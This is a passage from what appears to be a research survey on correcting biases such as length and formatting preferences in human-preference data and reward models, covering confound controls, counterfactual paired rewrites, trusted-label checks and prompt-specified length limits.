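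Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, add that such controls change what a model measures. A model trained after controlling for length or genre predicts which text people prefer among texts of similar length or genre. When they corrected a model of upvotes on Reddit stories for 70 suspect features, its AUROC of 0.79 fell by 0.05. They treat the corrected figure as a lower bound, because upvotes alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop came from removing bias and how much from removing signals of quality.

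### Bringing in outside information

These limits apply to passive data, in which raters compare whatever responses they are given. Interventions can supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues presented the same content in terse and elaborate wording, so the two versions shared one value of $\theta_i$ and the verdicts determined $c$. They also tried a less demanding check, which applies a correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With at least ten labelled items, the check approved no harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though from their sample we can conclude only that the error rate is at most about 6%.

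The paired versions work because the added wording has no content, so any preference for it is bias. Counterfactual pairs for reward models similarly depend on the rewrite changing the cue and nothing else that matters. This is easy to ensure for bold type but harder for length, because someone has to decide whether the added sentences are padding or useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues note that the guarantee for responses borrowed from other prompts depends on the assumed causal diagram and on the rule that a borrowed response always loses.

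ALBM makes length credit depend on the prompt, but it adds no outside information because it learns that credit from the same labels. The explicit length limits that Cai and colleagues add to prompts do provide new information, because they specify what the user wants. Response times may also help, since Xing found that in a separate dataset of visual comparisons they carried information about the size of a difference that single choices did not.

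Better identification solves only part of the problem, because even an exact correction can change other parts of a policy's behavior. In the worked example, the correction removed the whole length bonus, whose size was known, yet confidence still doubled.
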